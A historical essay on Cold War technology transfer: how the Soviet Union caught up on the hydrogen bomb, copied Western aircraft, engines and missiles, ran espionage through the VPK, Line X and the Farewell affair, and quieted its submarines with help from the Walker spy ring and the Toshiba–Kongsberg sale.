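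The theft also sped up the American programme. President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue on 31 January 1950, four days after Fuchs signed his confession, and an all-out programme followed six weeks later. Hirsch and Mathews (1990) say in *The H-Bomb* that the Fuchs case definitely influenced the second decision. Soviet leaders had held off from ordering anyone to build a hydrogen bomb, but they reacted to Truman's announcement by giving that order within four weeks. At that point neither country knew how to make the weapon that both eventually tested.

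### The idea of 1951

In early 1951 Teller and Ulam found a new approach, quite unlike the Super. The United States tested it on 1 November 1952. The explosion, code-named Mike, had a force of more than 10 million tons of TNT. The device weighed about 80 tons, so it was not yet a weapon that an aircraft could carry.

Bethe and Teller disagreed about how hard the idea had been to find. Bethe called the discovery largely accidental and thought it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Soviet project had taken a similar course. Teller told a government hearing in 1954 that it had been neither a great achievement nor a brilliant one, and that other good physicists would probably have found it, or something else, if they had tried. Soviet success within three years is about what one might expect from a capable rival if Teller was right, but it needs explaining if Bethe was.

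### Did the fallout give it away?

Hirsch and Mathews argued that competent scientists could have inferred the key idea without a spy, from the fallout of the Mike test, because an explosion in the open air scatters debris around the world. If so, the Americans who advocated an early test, including Teller, gave the secret away themselves.

Some well-informed people had worried about this at the time. Vannevar Bush urged the Secretary of State to postpone the test, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, said he and his fellow advisers had expected the Soviets to "get a lot of information out of it". Bush had good reason to worry because he had led the panel that reviewed the debris of the first Soviet atomic bomb, which showed the Americans what type of bomb it was and how it had been made.

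Bethe, interviewed in the 1980s, said the theory was probably true but added, "I can't prove it". He thought three years was about how long the Soviets would have needed to study the debris and build a bomb. He also said the British had told him in 1960 that the Americans gave them debris from the 1955 Soviet test, and that they got the idea from it. This account is second-hand, and the timing doesn't quite match his three years, because Britain tested its own hydrogen bomb in 1957.

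Lars-Erik De Geer, who analysed fallout for Sweden's defence research establishment, thought that debris had probably helped other countries. But in *The Radioactive Signature of the Hydrogen Bomb* (1991), he doubted that the clue Hirsch and Mathews picked out would have been enough. Anyone could have worked out that feature of the explosion from published research by 1962 at the latest, yet the bomb's principle stayed a mystery to most outsiders until 1979. De Geer proposed a different clue, which would have been harder to measure.

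Soviet veterans denied that their hydrogen bomb was borrowed. Yulii Khariton and Yuri Smirnov disputed Western claims about it in a lecture summarised in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Soviet scientists speak out* (1993). A Russian physics journal translated Hirsch and Mathews's article in the hope of drawing a response from the weapon designers. The response came five years later, in *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov, 1996). As with the atomic bomb, later claims are weaker evidence than documents from the time.

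The best of them is a top-secret laboratory report on American fallout, *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands* (Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues, 1955). It records that Soviet scientists caught debris from Mike only in March 1953, four months after the explosion. The sample had about a hundredth of the radioactivity the laboratory wanted for a thorough analysis. Their first systematic study came in the spring of 1954, during the next American test series, when aircraft fitted with filters flew some 390,000 kilometres over the Soviet Union and China. The study established that the new American bombs used fusion. It also concluded that they were similar to the Layer Cake, but they differed in the most important respect.

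Goncharov's evidence also suggests that the Soviets did not learn the secret from the Mike debris. A month after Mike, Beria told the scientists to make every effort on the Layer Cake, because reports suggested that the Americans had tested something of that type. On 14 January 1954 Zeldovich and Sakharov sent Khariton a sketch of a new kind of bomb that came close to the American approach but missed the essential step. If anyone had worked out the secret from the debris, these two would surely have heard about it during the previous year.

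They or their colleagues found the missing step in March and April 1954. By Goncharov's account, news of a huge American explosion on 1 March convinced them that an effective method existed. They had just abandoned the Tube and were losing faith in larger versions of the Layer Cake, so they could work out by elimination roughly where to look. The American test therefore helped them by showing that the problem had a solution, but this hint was useful only because they already knew which approaches failed.

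Hirsch and Mathews argue convincingly that debris could have revealed the idea, but their case that it did is weak. Independent discovery, with that hint, is much more likely, though the record has a gap in the weeks that matter. Goncharov says that the work moved too fast for anyone to write reports on who had thought of what, and he found only one document from the period that helps clarify this, dated August 1954, so a spy remains possible. In 2008, a book by Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman claimed that a spy at Los Alamos had supplied the secret. Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008) reports that historians called the case sketchy but worth investigating.

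### The paper lost on a train

The secret may also have leaked through carelessness. In January 1953 the Princeton physicist John Wheeler, who ran one of the hydrogen bomb projects, lost six pages explaining how the Americans had solved the problem.

The pages came from a history that the staff of a congressional committee were compiling to discredit Oppenheimer and other opponents of the bomb. Their chief, William Borden, had put the whole story into one 91-page document, although such information was usually compartmentalised. The full history was top secret. Wheeler's extract was perhaps its most sensitive part, but the staff classified it only as secret, which let them send it by registered mail instead of with an armed guard.

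Wheeler took the extract on an overnight train to Washington and, by his account, read it in his berth and put it back in its envelope. In the morning he took the envelope into the toilet, wedged it behind some pipes and forgot it. When he remembered, he climbed on a washstand to watch the next occupant through a grate, and retrieved the envelope as soon as the man came out. It seemed untouched, but when he looked inside half an hour later, the six pages were gone.

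Wheeler searched the bedding and the rubbish and checked the station's lost-property office. The FBI took the carriage apart, tried to trace the other passengers and found nothing. It thought Wheeler had most likely never put the pages back and that someone had swept them up with the rubbish, which the railway destroyed in a vat of lye. The committee dismissed Borden, but Wheeler got only a reprimand because the Atomic Energy Commission thought he was too valuable to lose. That November Borden wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent, and the accusation led to the hearing through which Oppenheimer lost his security clearance.

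There is no sign that the paper reached Moscow. It has not turned up in a foreign archive, and Wellerstein points out that Soviet intelligence, which has boasted of its other atomic successes, would probably have claimed this one too. A thief would also have had to take one secret document from the envelope and leave another. The sketch of January 1954 is further evidence, because it shows that a year after the train journey the best Soviet designers still lacked the information in those six pages.

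### The dates

De Geer gives most of the test dates below. The last column shows how long each country took to get from its first atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb of the new type.

| Country | First test of the new type | Years behind the United States | Years since its first atomic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 November 1952 | – | 7.3 |
| Soviet Union | 22 November 1955 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
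| Britain | 1957 | 4 to 5 | About 5 |
| China | 17 June 1967 | 14.6 | 2.7 |
| France | 24 August 1968 | 15.8 | 8.5 |

The American lead over the Soviet Union was thus about three years, or nine months if the Layer Cake counts as a hydrogen bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, an American panel under Bethe judged from the bomb's debris that fusion had supplied no more than 20% of its power, so it was not a "true" hydrogen bomb. But an aircraft could carry it, and *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) puts its force at 20 times that of the Nagasaki bomb. If only usable weapons count, the United States arguably had no lead in August 1953.

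On the stricter definition, almost the whole lead came from having the idea first. Both countries took about 20 months to get from the idea to a test. A shortage of plutonium, rather than the lack of a design, had held up the earlier Soviet atomic bomb. By 1954 the Soviets had the materials, calculation methods and experienced staff, partly thanks to the Layer Cake, so they could develop a new idea as fast as the Americans had. If a spy had given them the idea in 1951, the lead might have been much shorter, though they still had some of that preparation to do.

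China and France are harder to explain. Liu Xiyao, the administrator who led the Chinese project, said that it could get no secret foreign data but had learned from published reports. He added that China had the necessary fundamentals from the outset, which De Geer takes as a possible hint of Soviet help before China and the Soviet Union fell out. Bethe called China's speed a puzzle he could not solve. France collected fallout less effectively than the Americans did and received no samples from them. When it first tested an atomic bomb in 1960, France already knew that hydrogen bombs worked, but it still took longer to get from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb than the United States, which had started without knowing that a hydrogen bomb was possible.

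## Soviet copying of Western aircraft, missiles and electronics, 1944–1985

Soviet aircraft designers could often take apart the Western machines they copied, whereas the scientists who built the first Soviet atomic and hydrogen bombs had stolen papers but no American bomb. Between 1944 and 1958 the Soviet Union obtained a Western heavy bomber, a jet engine and a guided missile, and put copies of all three into service. By the 1970s the government had made copying routine, with official requests, budgets and yearly scores.

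### A bomber taken apart

The American B-29 was the heaviest bomber yet built. The programme cost about $3 billion, more than the Manhattan Project, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009). The Soviet Union asked for 120 B-29s under Lend-Lease, but the United States ignored the request.

On 29 July 1944, a B-29 with electrical trouble landed at Vladivostok after a raid on Manchuria, less than eight weeks after the bomber's first combat mission. The Soviet Union was still at peace with Japan and Stalin did not want to provoke it, so Soviet officials interned the crew and kept the aircraft. Two more B-29s landed nearby and a fourth crashed. The United States made no concerted effort to recover the aircraft because it wanted good relations with the Soviet Union, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*.

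In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 within two years. Tupolev was developing his own bomber, but it was late and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment. He could hardly object to the order, because he had already spent years as a prisoner on an absurd charge of selling an aircraft design to the Germans, and Beria was enforcing the deadline.

Tupolev's engineers took apart one of their three B-29s in the reverse of Boeing's assembly order, kept another for reference and flew the third to gather data and train crews. They weighed, measured and photographed each part, identified its materials and redrew it in metric units, producing about 105,000 drawings. Some 900 factories and institutes worked on the project. Stalin wanted an exact copy because changing one part would force changes to others. Some suppliers lobbied for their own products, but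 Tupolev refused, partly because Beria might have mistaken a harmless change for treason.

Soviet engineers still could not make an exact copy. Soviet mills could not roll aluminium sheet to American thicknesses, so for each part the engineers had to choose between a slightly thicker metric sheet, which added weight, and a slightly thinner one, which might be too weak. They chose well enough to keep the aircraft within one percent of its target weight. They also had to analyse and reproduce American plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants. The fire-control system was the hardest item to copy. It used analogue computers to aim and fire the guns remotely, and it needed parts and switches that Soviet industry had never made.

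The B-29's engine was easier because Soviet factories had already built engines under licence from its American maker, Wright, and had a suitable engine of their own. Earlier legal purchases therefore made the copying quicker.

The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the B-29, first flew on 19 May 1947 and entered service in 1949, about five years after the original. The Soviet air force had not expected a Soviet-designed heavy bomber until the early 1950s, according to *An American in Moscow*, an article from Ingenium, Canada's national science museums. Copying may have saved one to four years.

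The Tu-4 was soon out of date as a weapon. A Tu-4 made the first Soviet airdrop of an atomic bomb on 18 October 1951, but that same month Soviet-built MiG-15 jets over Korea shot down so many B-29s, the bomber it was copied from, that the United States stopped sending them out in daylight. The project's more lasting benefit may have been to Soviet industry. In *Carbon Copy Bomber*, the historian Walter Boyne argues that it modernized every part of that industry, from design bureaus to the smallest supplier.

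### An engine bought and a missile recovered

The MiG-15's engine was also a copy, of the Rolls-Royce Nene. Britain sold the Soviet Union 25 Nene jet engines and 30 of the smaller Derwent in 1946 and 1947. When his advisers suggested the purchase, Stalin reportedly asked what kind of fool would sell his own secrets. The Nene had more than twice the thrust of the German wartime engines that Soviet factories were then copying.

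Vladimir Klimov's design bureau took the Nene apart and put a copy, the RD-45, into production. The turbine blades were the hardest part to copy, because they spin at high speed in very hot gas. Rolls-Royce made them from a nickel alloy called Nimonic 80, and Soviet metallurgists had to work out its composition and then learn to produce it reliably. A popular story, which may be true, says that Soviet visitors to a Rolls-Royce factory picked up metal shavings on the soles of their shoes, but the Soviets had little need for the shavings once they had the engines.

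The MiG-15 first flew on 30 December 1947 and entered service in 1949. Its airframe was a Soviet design that drew on German research into swept wings. The Royal Navy's first Nene-powered fighter, the Attacker, did not reach a squadron until August 1951. Britain gained little advantage in the air from having the engine first, because the Soviet Union put it into a front-line fighter sooner.

The third example was the Sidewinder, an American missile that steers itself towards the heat of an aircraft's engine. Taiwanese pilots fired Sidewinders at Chinese MiG-17s in September 1958, and one lodged in a MiG without exploding. The Chinese were slow to pass it on to Moscow, and Khrushchev later complained about the delay. Soviet engineers copied the missile as the K-13.

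Soviet fighters already carried guided missiles, but these followed a radar beam that the pilot had to keep pointed at the target. The Sidewinder guided itself and was much simpler. Small wheels on its tail fins, spun by the passing air, kept it from rolling. The engineers' main task was to reproduce the seeker, in which a spinning mirror focuses heat onto a small detector. Gennady Sokolovsky, a Soviet missile engineer, later compared the captured Sidewinder to a university course in missile design. Some accounts say that Stig Wennerström, a Swedish air force officer, also gave the Soviets documents on the Sidewinder, so the captured missile may not have been their only source.

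| Original | Original in service | Reached the Soviet Union | Copy in service | Arrival to service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-29 bomber | 1944 | July 1944 | Tu-4, 1949 | About 5 years |
| Nene engine | 1951 in a British fighter | 1946–47 | In the MiG-15, 1949 | 2 to 3 years |
| Sidewinder missile | 1956 | After September 1958 | K-13, about 1960–61 | 2 to 3 years |

Engineers can see many details in a finished example that drawings leave out, but Soviet industry still spent most of the time shown in the table making materials and components it had not made before. The B-29 had far more of these than the Sidewinder.

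### Copying to order

The copies of the 1940s and 1950s depended on luck or a willing seller, but by the 1970s the Soviet Union had a permanent system for getting what its designers wanted. The fullest public description is the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), which the Pentagon released that September to warn contractors and allied governments. The report names no authors, but the CIA probably wrote it. Robert Gates, then the CIA's head of analysis, sent out copies the day it came out and told recipients in his covering note, *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* (1985), that "you may find the graphics and style familiar".

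A Soviet design bureau that wanted a Western document or machine sent a request through its ministry to the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK in its Russian initials), which oversaw all Soviet weapons development. If the VPK approved the request, it set a priority and a spending limit and assigned the request to one or more collecting agencies. Many requests named the Western firm that had the item, and some named the person. In the late 1970s, for example, three ministries jointly asked for memory components for a cruise missile's computer. The VPK gave this request its highest priority, allowed 170,000 rubles for it and assigned it to the KGB. Each year the VPK issued 3,000 to 5,000 new, amended or renewed requests and had about half a billion rubles to spend on them.

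The best-known collectors belonged to Line X, the foreign arm of the KGB's directorate for science and technology. It had nearly 300 officers abroad, most of them trained scientists who posed as science attachés or trade officials. Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB officer who served in Tokyo, recalled that the 25 Line X officers there sent home about a ton of samples and documents every two weeks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East* (1997).

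The GRU, Soviet military intelligence, was a larger collector than the KGB's Line X. It had about 1,500 officers abroad, all of whom collected technical information, and it probably filled two to ten times as many requests from five important defence ministries as the KGB did. The Polish, Czechoslovak, East German and Hungarian services also helped, and Western officials watched them less closely. William Bell, a radar specialist at Hughes Aircraft in California, spied for Polish intelligence from 1978 to 1981. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the information he supplied advanced Soviet technology by about five years.

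About 90% of the roughly 100,000 documents the Soviets collected each year were unclassified. Reports by NASA and its contractors were the most important unclassified source on aerospace, and they saved Soviet engineers years of work on a space shuttle very similar to the American one. Soviet scientists also attended conferences on subjects such as radar and optics, and the VPK had picked out some of these conferences in advance as likely sources.

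Intelligence services filled 60 to 70% of the requests that the collectors fully satisfied, but about 90% of those that Soviet officials judged most significant.

A second programme bought equipment in bulk for Soviet production lines, often through Western middlemen who used front companies and false export papers. One middleman, the West German Richard Mueller, had more than 75 firms at one time. From the early 1970s to the early 1980s, the Soviet Union acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western machinery for making microchips. A later illegal sale of machine tools helped it make quieter submarine propellers.

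### What the scores measured

Each ministry judged how useful its acquisitions had been and estimated how much money they had saved. The VPK compiled the results in an annual report to the government and the Communist Party's Central Committee. For the five-year plan of 1976–80, the VPK recorded more than 3,500 requests fully satisfied and 1.4 billion rubles saved in research costs.

The most quoted figure in the American paper is that Western technology benefited more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year in the early 1980s, or virtually all of them. The figure includes every project that a Western document or machine helped in any way, so it does not show that Soviet military research depended almost entirely on Western technology.

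The material raised what the Soviets called the technical level of the work in several thousand projects a year. It removed or shortened a stage of research in more than a thousand projects and prompted several hundred new ones. In about a hundred projects, it changed the technical approach to a weapon or improved the way factories made it. Soviet designers used only about half of the more than 30,000 pieces of hardware collected in the five-year plan, and a fifth of the more than 400,000 documents. They considered only 5 to 10% of the 3,500 requests that were met, or 175 to 350 in five years, among the most significant.

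Some of those acquisitions were very valuable. The best example is the radar of the American F-18 fighter, which could find and attack aircraft flying below it. Soviet engineers based the radars in their own new fighters on documents about it, borrowing methods of signal processing, terrain mapping and component design. They estimated that this saved five years and 35 million rubles. Documents on the F-18 and the older F-14 also led to two long-term projects for a new air-to-air missile and helped the Soviets design equipment to jam the American radars. Western documents also cut two years from research into fuzes for bombs and shells.

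These estimates come from people inside the Soviet system, and they are as uncertain as any other figure for time saved. The Office of the Secretary of Defense acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings to make themselves look important, but still thought the totals conservative because they left out capital costs. That argument is reasonable for money but less helpful for judging how much time was saved.

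The paper also acknowledges that, despite the years saved in research, the basic time the Soviet Union took to field an advanced weapon "remains about the same". Soviet designers apparently used the savings to build better weapons and start additional ones. If so, the five years saved on the F-18 radar may have put a much better radar in fighters that were due at about that date anyway, rather than bringing the fighters into service five years sooner.

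### Farewell

Much of what the West knew about the VPK came from Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer and KGB officer. He had served in Paris from 1965 to 1970 and then returned to Moscow to evaluate the material that Line X collected. In 1980 he contacted a French businessman, a friend who had once helped him hide a drunken car accident from his superiors, and offered to spy for France. French counterintelligence gave him the code name Farewell.

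Vetrov supplied about 4,000 KGB documents between the spring of 1981 and early 1982, according to *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss, 1996). Gus Weiss handled technology policy on the American National Security Council at the time. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024) gives the figure as 4,000 pages, which would be a much smaller haul. Vetrov also identified more than 200 Line X officers and provided over 100 leads on their agents. He never asked for money, and seems to have acted out of disgust with Soviet life and perhaps a grudge against the KGB.

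President Mitterrand told President Reagan about the source in the summer of 1981. Western officials now had the VPK's requests and could see what Soviet industry lacked. They also learned that Soviet computing was further behind than the CIA had believed possible.

Vetrov's spying ended because of a crime not directly connected with it. He stabbed his mistress in a parked car in Moscow and killed a man who came to the window. She survived, and a court sent him to prison for the murder. The KGB later discovered that he was a spy and executed him. Oleson dates his disappearance to February 1982 and his execution to January 1983, while Air & Space Forces Magazine dates both events about nine months later or more.

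The more visible of the West's two responses was to expel Soviet officers and arrest their agents. France expelled 47 Soviet officials in 1983. Oleson adds that other countries expelled another 150 Line X officers over the next year and that the KGB withdrew 200 more, effectively crippling Line X. These numbers look too high. According to the Pentagon's paper, Line X had just under 300 officers abroad, and 25 countries expelled a total of 141 Soviet citizens in 1983, not all of whom could have belonged to Line X.

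The other response was sabotage. In January 1982 Weiss suggested to CIA director William Casey that the agency tamper with some of the items on the Soviet list and then supply them. Computer chips would pass inspection and fail later, and designs would contain hidden errors. Weiss thought the scheme would work even if the Soviets discovered it, because they would then have to doubt everything else they had stolen. Reagan approved. Oleson lists flawed turbines, misleading designs for stealth aircraft and a space shuttle design that NASA had rejected. The shuttle design cannot have done lasting harm, since the Soviet shuttle that flew in 1988 closely resembled the American one.

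The best-known story about this campaign is probably false, or at least unproven. Thomas Reed, a former National Security Council official, wrote in a memoir that the CIA planted a flaw in Canadian control software before the KGB stole it for a gas pipeline. The software supposedly ran normally for some months, then raised the pressure until the pipe burst, causing an explosion in Siberia. In his account, American officers first took the explosion for a missile launch or a small nuclear blast.

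Oleson tells the story in full but gives the objections in his footnotes. Thomas Rid, a scholar of cyber conflict, found no press reports from 1982 confirming the explosion and considered the evidence too thin to prove software sabotage. The American government has released nothing to support the story, and a former KGB official has denied it. Accounts also date the explosion differently, from April to October 1982. April is hardly possible if Weiss proposed the operation in January, the first shipments followed within a few months and the software then ran properly for another four or five months.

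The claim that the CIA supplied some faulty goods is more plausible, but it also comes mainly from participants and their friends. No one has produced a Soviet estimate of how much time the sabotage wasted.

### Whether copying closed the gap

American officials disagreed about how much the losses mattered. Maynard Anderson, who was responsible for security plans at the Pentagon, thought theft was cutting American leads in half. Others pointed to the Soviet navy's Kirov-class cruiser, which had parts copied from American systems but went to sea before them. The FBI thought people were overstating the losses, according to Kenneth DeGraffenreid, who oversaw intelligence programmes for the National Security Council. The prevailing view in government was that Soviet industry was so inefficient that it would always be a generation behind.

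The public paper of September 1985 seemed to support the alarm. It estimated that purchases and theft had cut the Western lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years. But *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), a secret CIA report written six months earlier, had concluded that the Soviet Union had little prospect of catching up in computing. It compared when equivalent Soviet and American civilian products were first delivered and found an American lead in every field.

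| Product | Soviet lag in years |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3 to 5 |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4 to 6 |
| Mainframe computers | 7 to 8 |
| High-performance magnetic disks | About 10 |

The two reports agree fairly well on the Soviet position in 1985, at least for chips, and differ more in emphasis and on the trend. Copying and imported machinery had closed roughly half the gap in microelectronics in a decade. But the CIA expected the American lead in all the main computer technologies to grow by another one to three years by 1986. The lag would have been even longer if it had included quality and the number of machines produced. Western and Japanese firms sold more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was a hundred to a thousand times smaller.

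The mainframes show why it is hard to catch up by copying. The Soviet Union and its allies based their first Ryad computers on IBM's System/360 and the next family on the System/370. Both appeared seven to eight years after the originals. Copying saved the Soviets much of the cost of designing computers and let them run IBM's software, so they had good reason to stay with IBM's designs. But by the time they finished each copy, IBM had moved on. A country that waited for the next IBM machine before starting its own would stay about as far behind unless it learned to copy faster.

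The Soviet Union got similar results from a factory it bought legally. Japanese engineers built a plant in Yerevan to make plated-wire memory, a kind of computer memory that resists radiation. They handed it over in December 1976, the same year their own company stopped making this memory. The plant could in theory produce 120 million bits a year, but it made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months. The CIA's source blamed poor Soviet metals for the shortfall.

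In a secret estimate reproduced in the National Intelligence Council's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* (1984), American intelligence agencies judged from such cases that heavy use of Western designs reinforced the Soviet Union's technological inferiority and its dependence on the West. They also judged that it left Soviet weapons open to Western countermeasures, presumably because Western engineers already knew how the originals worked.

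However, the lag does not prove that copying was a mistake. The CIA attributed the lag partly to central planning, pressure to meet production quotas, poor incentives for innovation and a fear that computers might help opponents of the regime. It also blamed excessive secrecy, which meant that programmers often repeated work that colleagues elsewhere had already done. These problems would have hampered Soviet designers even if they had never seen an IBM machine. Copying probably made the problems easier to tolerate while taking engineers and money away from Soviet designs.

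Those designs were sometimes good. The M-10, a computer that Mikhail Kartsev designed in Moscow, may have been the most powerful in the country for some years. Soviet basic science was also strong, and a Soviet physicist published theory that American engineers later used in designing stealth aircraft. According to the Pentagon's paper, the weakness was in engineering, particularly in getting advanced devices into mass production. Stolen drawings could only partly help with that.

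Soviet weapons did not always lag as far behind as Soviet computers. The National Intelligence Council put Soviet military technology as a whole about five years behind the West's in the early 1980s and expected the gap to shrink further. The Soviet Union modernised its weapons so often that it fielded new computer technology about six years faster than the United States, on average. An American lead of five years in the laboratory could therefore disappear by the time both sides had deployed the technology. Faster deployment did not help with tasks that needed more computing power than the Soviets had, such as defence against ballistic missiles.

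Copying chips was also becoming harder. In the 1970s Soviet engineers had copied the Intel 8080A microprocessor closely enough to reuse its part number. Newer chips had hundreds of thousands of connections, and a copier had to trace them, understand how they worked together and master the manufacturing process. The CIA estimated that a team of engineers would need one to four years to copy a Western microprocessor. Software was much easier to copy, because even a novice with one copy of a program could immediately start making more.

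## Submarine quieting: the Walker spy ring and the Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

For most of the 1960s and 1970s, Soviet submarines were so loud that American ones could follow them for weeks. By the mid-1980s, the newest Soviet boats were about as quiet as most of their American counterparts. American officials blamed John Walker, a navy communications specialist who had spied for the Soviet Union since 1967, and companies in Japan and Norway that had illegally sold the Soviets machines for shaping ship propellers. But Soviet engineers had also made real progress on their own before the machines arrived.

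### How navies hear submarines

Light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater, but low-frequency sound can cross an ocean. Navies therefore search for submarines mainly by listening. A submarine's noise also interferes with its own sonar.

*Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken 1988), a study for the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, describes three sources of submarine noise. Engines, pumps and generators shake the hull, which is the hardest problem for a nuclear submarine. The hull also makes noise as it pushes water aside. The propeller makes noise when bubbles form and collapse around it, and when its blades pass through the uneven flow behind the hull. A seven-bladed propeller turning twice a second produces a beat 14 times a second. Steady tones like this carry a long way, and a computer can detect them by adding up the sound at one frequency until it stands out from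 the random noise of the sea.

From the 1950s the United States laid chains of microphones on the seabed, a system called SOSUS. In 1961 it tracked an American missile submarine from the western Atlantic to Britain, according to IUSSCAA's *SOSUS IUSS Log*, a chronology kept by the system's veterans. By 1974 SOSUS had 22 installations. The system also helped the navy quiet its own submarines by picking up unwanted tones that engineers could trace to a particular machine.

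*The Third Battle* (Cote 2003), a history of American anti-submarine warfare, calls 1960 to 1980 the navy's "happy time". In 1965 Robert Morse, the navy's research chief, told Congress that American submarines had gained their large acoustic advantage because engineers had looked at every piece of machinery, how it was mounted and how its pumps connected to the sea. Morse said there were "no secrets or no real magic" in the technology and that the Soviets could take the same steps, although doing so would not be easy.

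The navy itself had trouble with this work. The submarine *Gurnard* was surprisingly noisy, although its design had no particular flaw. Contractors had supplied equipment with many small imperfections, and the shipyard had not checked it well enough.

American planners expected the Soviets to catch up soon, but the submarines they deployed from 1968 were still easy to hear. By some measures the American advantage had grown by the early 1970s. Navy experts then confidently but wrongly predicted that the Delta-class missile submarines of 1976 would be much quieter. In the spring of 1978 the American submarine *Batfish* trailed a Soviet missile submarine in the Atlantic.

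### What Walker gave away

If Morse was right, the valuable secret was how easily the Americans could track Soviet submarines, rather than how to make a submarine quiet. To protect that secret, the navy's ships and aircraft only listened when they followed up a SOSUS detection, because active sonar would have alerted the Soviet crew that they had been found.

Walker began spying in 1967, when his restaurant business was failing and he could not pay his debts, according to ClearanceJobs' *Codename Wind Flyer* (2022). In 1973 he brought in his friend Jerry Whitworth, another navy communications specialist. He also brought in his son and his brother Arthur, who worked for a defence contractor. The FBI arrested Walker in 1985. He maintained that he might have kept spying if not for his ex-wife, Barbara, whom his Soviet handlers had warned him about, according to USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest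 Betrayal* (2014).

The CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case* reports that the Walker ring let the Soviet Union read secure American naval messages from 1967 to 1984. Walker could also supply details of submarine operations, war plans and SOSUS, according to an article reproduced by the Submarine Force Museum.

The Soviet navy changed its tactics before it changed most of its submarines. In the mid-1970s it was still practising attacks on distant sea lanes, but it soon turned to protecting its missile submarines close to home. New missiles with a range of about 4,000 miles made this possible, because the submarines could now hit their targets without passing the American listening chains. American intelligence analysts could not explain the change until they learned about Walker in 1985. Cote concludes that Walker's information had shown the Soviets how vulnerable their missile submarines were.

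The link between Walker and quieter submarines is weaker. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (1987), Soviet designers had known about silencing methods for years but began to use them only when Walker's revelations forced them to accept how noisy their boats were. The design of one Soviet submarine, Project 696, was complete by 1975, but the navy then cancelled it under a new doctrine that put more weight on quietness and less on speed. Rule (2013), in *The BELUGA Class Soviet SS and the Walker Spy Ring Impact*, considers the cancellation an obvious result of Walker's spying. It may be, but the account of the project that Rule quotes does not mention Walker.

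A Soviet analyst could also have learned part of the secret legally. Morse described the American advantage in a congressional hearing two years before Walker started spying, and a Senate hearing in 1974 covered the number of SOSUS installations. Walker's material was probably more persuasive, because reports of actual tracking are harder to dismiss than an American official's boast.

John Lehman, the secretary of the navy, went further and said that the ring was responsible "in no small measure" for teaching the Soviets how to make submarines quiet. This is doubtful, because naval messages could show the Soviets that the Americans had found their submarines but would seldom explain how to mount a turbine to reduce noise.

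### The sale

In the autumn of 1979, the Soviet trade organisation Tekmashimport asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm, to find a supplier of computer-controlled milling machines, which cut metal to a programmed shape. The firm's Moscow representative, Hitori Kumagai, helped find Toshiba Machine, just over half owned by the electronics giant Toshiba. C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses, took over as broker because the authorities were already watching Wako Koeki's exports.

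The Soviet buyers insisted on controllers from Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, Norway's state-owned arms manufacturer. They knew its products because they had ordered 58 of its control systems for an energy equipment factory in the mid-1970s.

The United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to agree on what to withhold from communist countries. Its rules allowed the sale of machine tools that could move along two axes at once. An axis is a direction in which the machine can move or tilt the cutter or workpiece. Cutting the twisted surface of a propeller blade accurately in one continuous operation takes several axes, and the main Toshiba machines had nine.

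| Item | Contract | Price | What the exporters told officials | In Leningrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four nine-axis milling machines (Toshiba Machine) | April 1981 | $17.4 million | A two-axis model for a civilian electric power project | Two installed by December 1983, the others later |
| Controllers and software (Kongsberg) | April 1981 | About $2 million | A permitted two-axis version | Installed with the machines |
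| Four five-axis milling machines (Toshiba Machine) | April 1983 | $10.7 million | Drilling machines | All working by late 1984 |

Most of these details come from King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). It lists Kongsberg's share as $10.4 million, but that figure appears to be for Toshiba's second contract. Wicken puts the Norwegian contract at about $2 million.

The nine-axis machines were two storeys high and weighed more than 100 tonnes each, but the companies got them out of Japan with false papers. Customs officers in Japan and Norway could not inspect such equipment properly, so they relied on what the companies wrote. The Soviet Union also acquired some of the tacit knowledge that went with the machines, because staff from both firms travelled to the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad to install them and train the operators, and the sellers agreed to provide service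 for five years.

Wicken gives several reasons why Kongsberg's employees broke CoCom's export rules. Their computer division was close to bankruptcy and needed orders. Many European engineers regarded CoCom as a way to protect American industry, and the rules shut Kongsberg out of the market for the advanced systems it was best at making.

Kongsberg had broken export rules before. Norwegian police found that 140 of its controllers had reached the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1984, most attached to other European firms' machines, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*. Bown (2023) writes in *The Return of Export Controls* that the firm had been working with toolmakers in France, Germany, Italy and Britain since the early 1970s. But most of the illegal systems had three axes, and Wicken doubts that these did much to improve Soviet production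 technology.

The secret came out because of a dispute among the sellers. Wako Koeki dismissed Kumagai, who reportedly threatened to expose the deal unless Toshiba Machine paid him. The company refused, and in December 1985 he wrote to CoCom. In another account, the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines were getting quieter and traced the change to the sale. Both may be true, but the letter is better documented. By then the first contracts were more than four years old and all the machines were probably in use.

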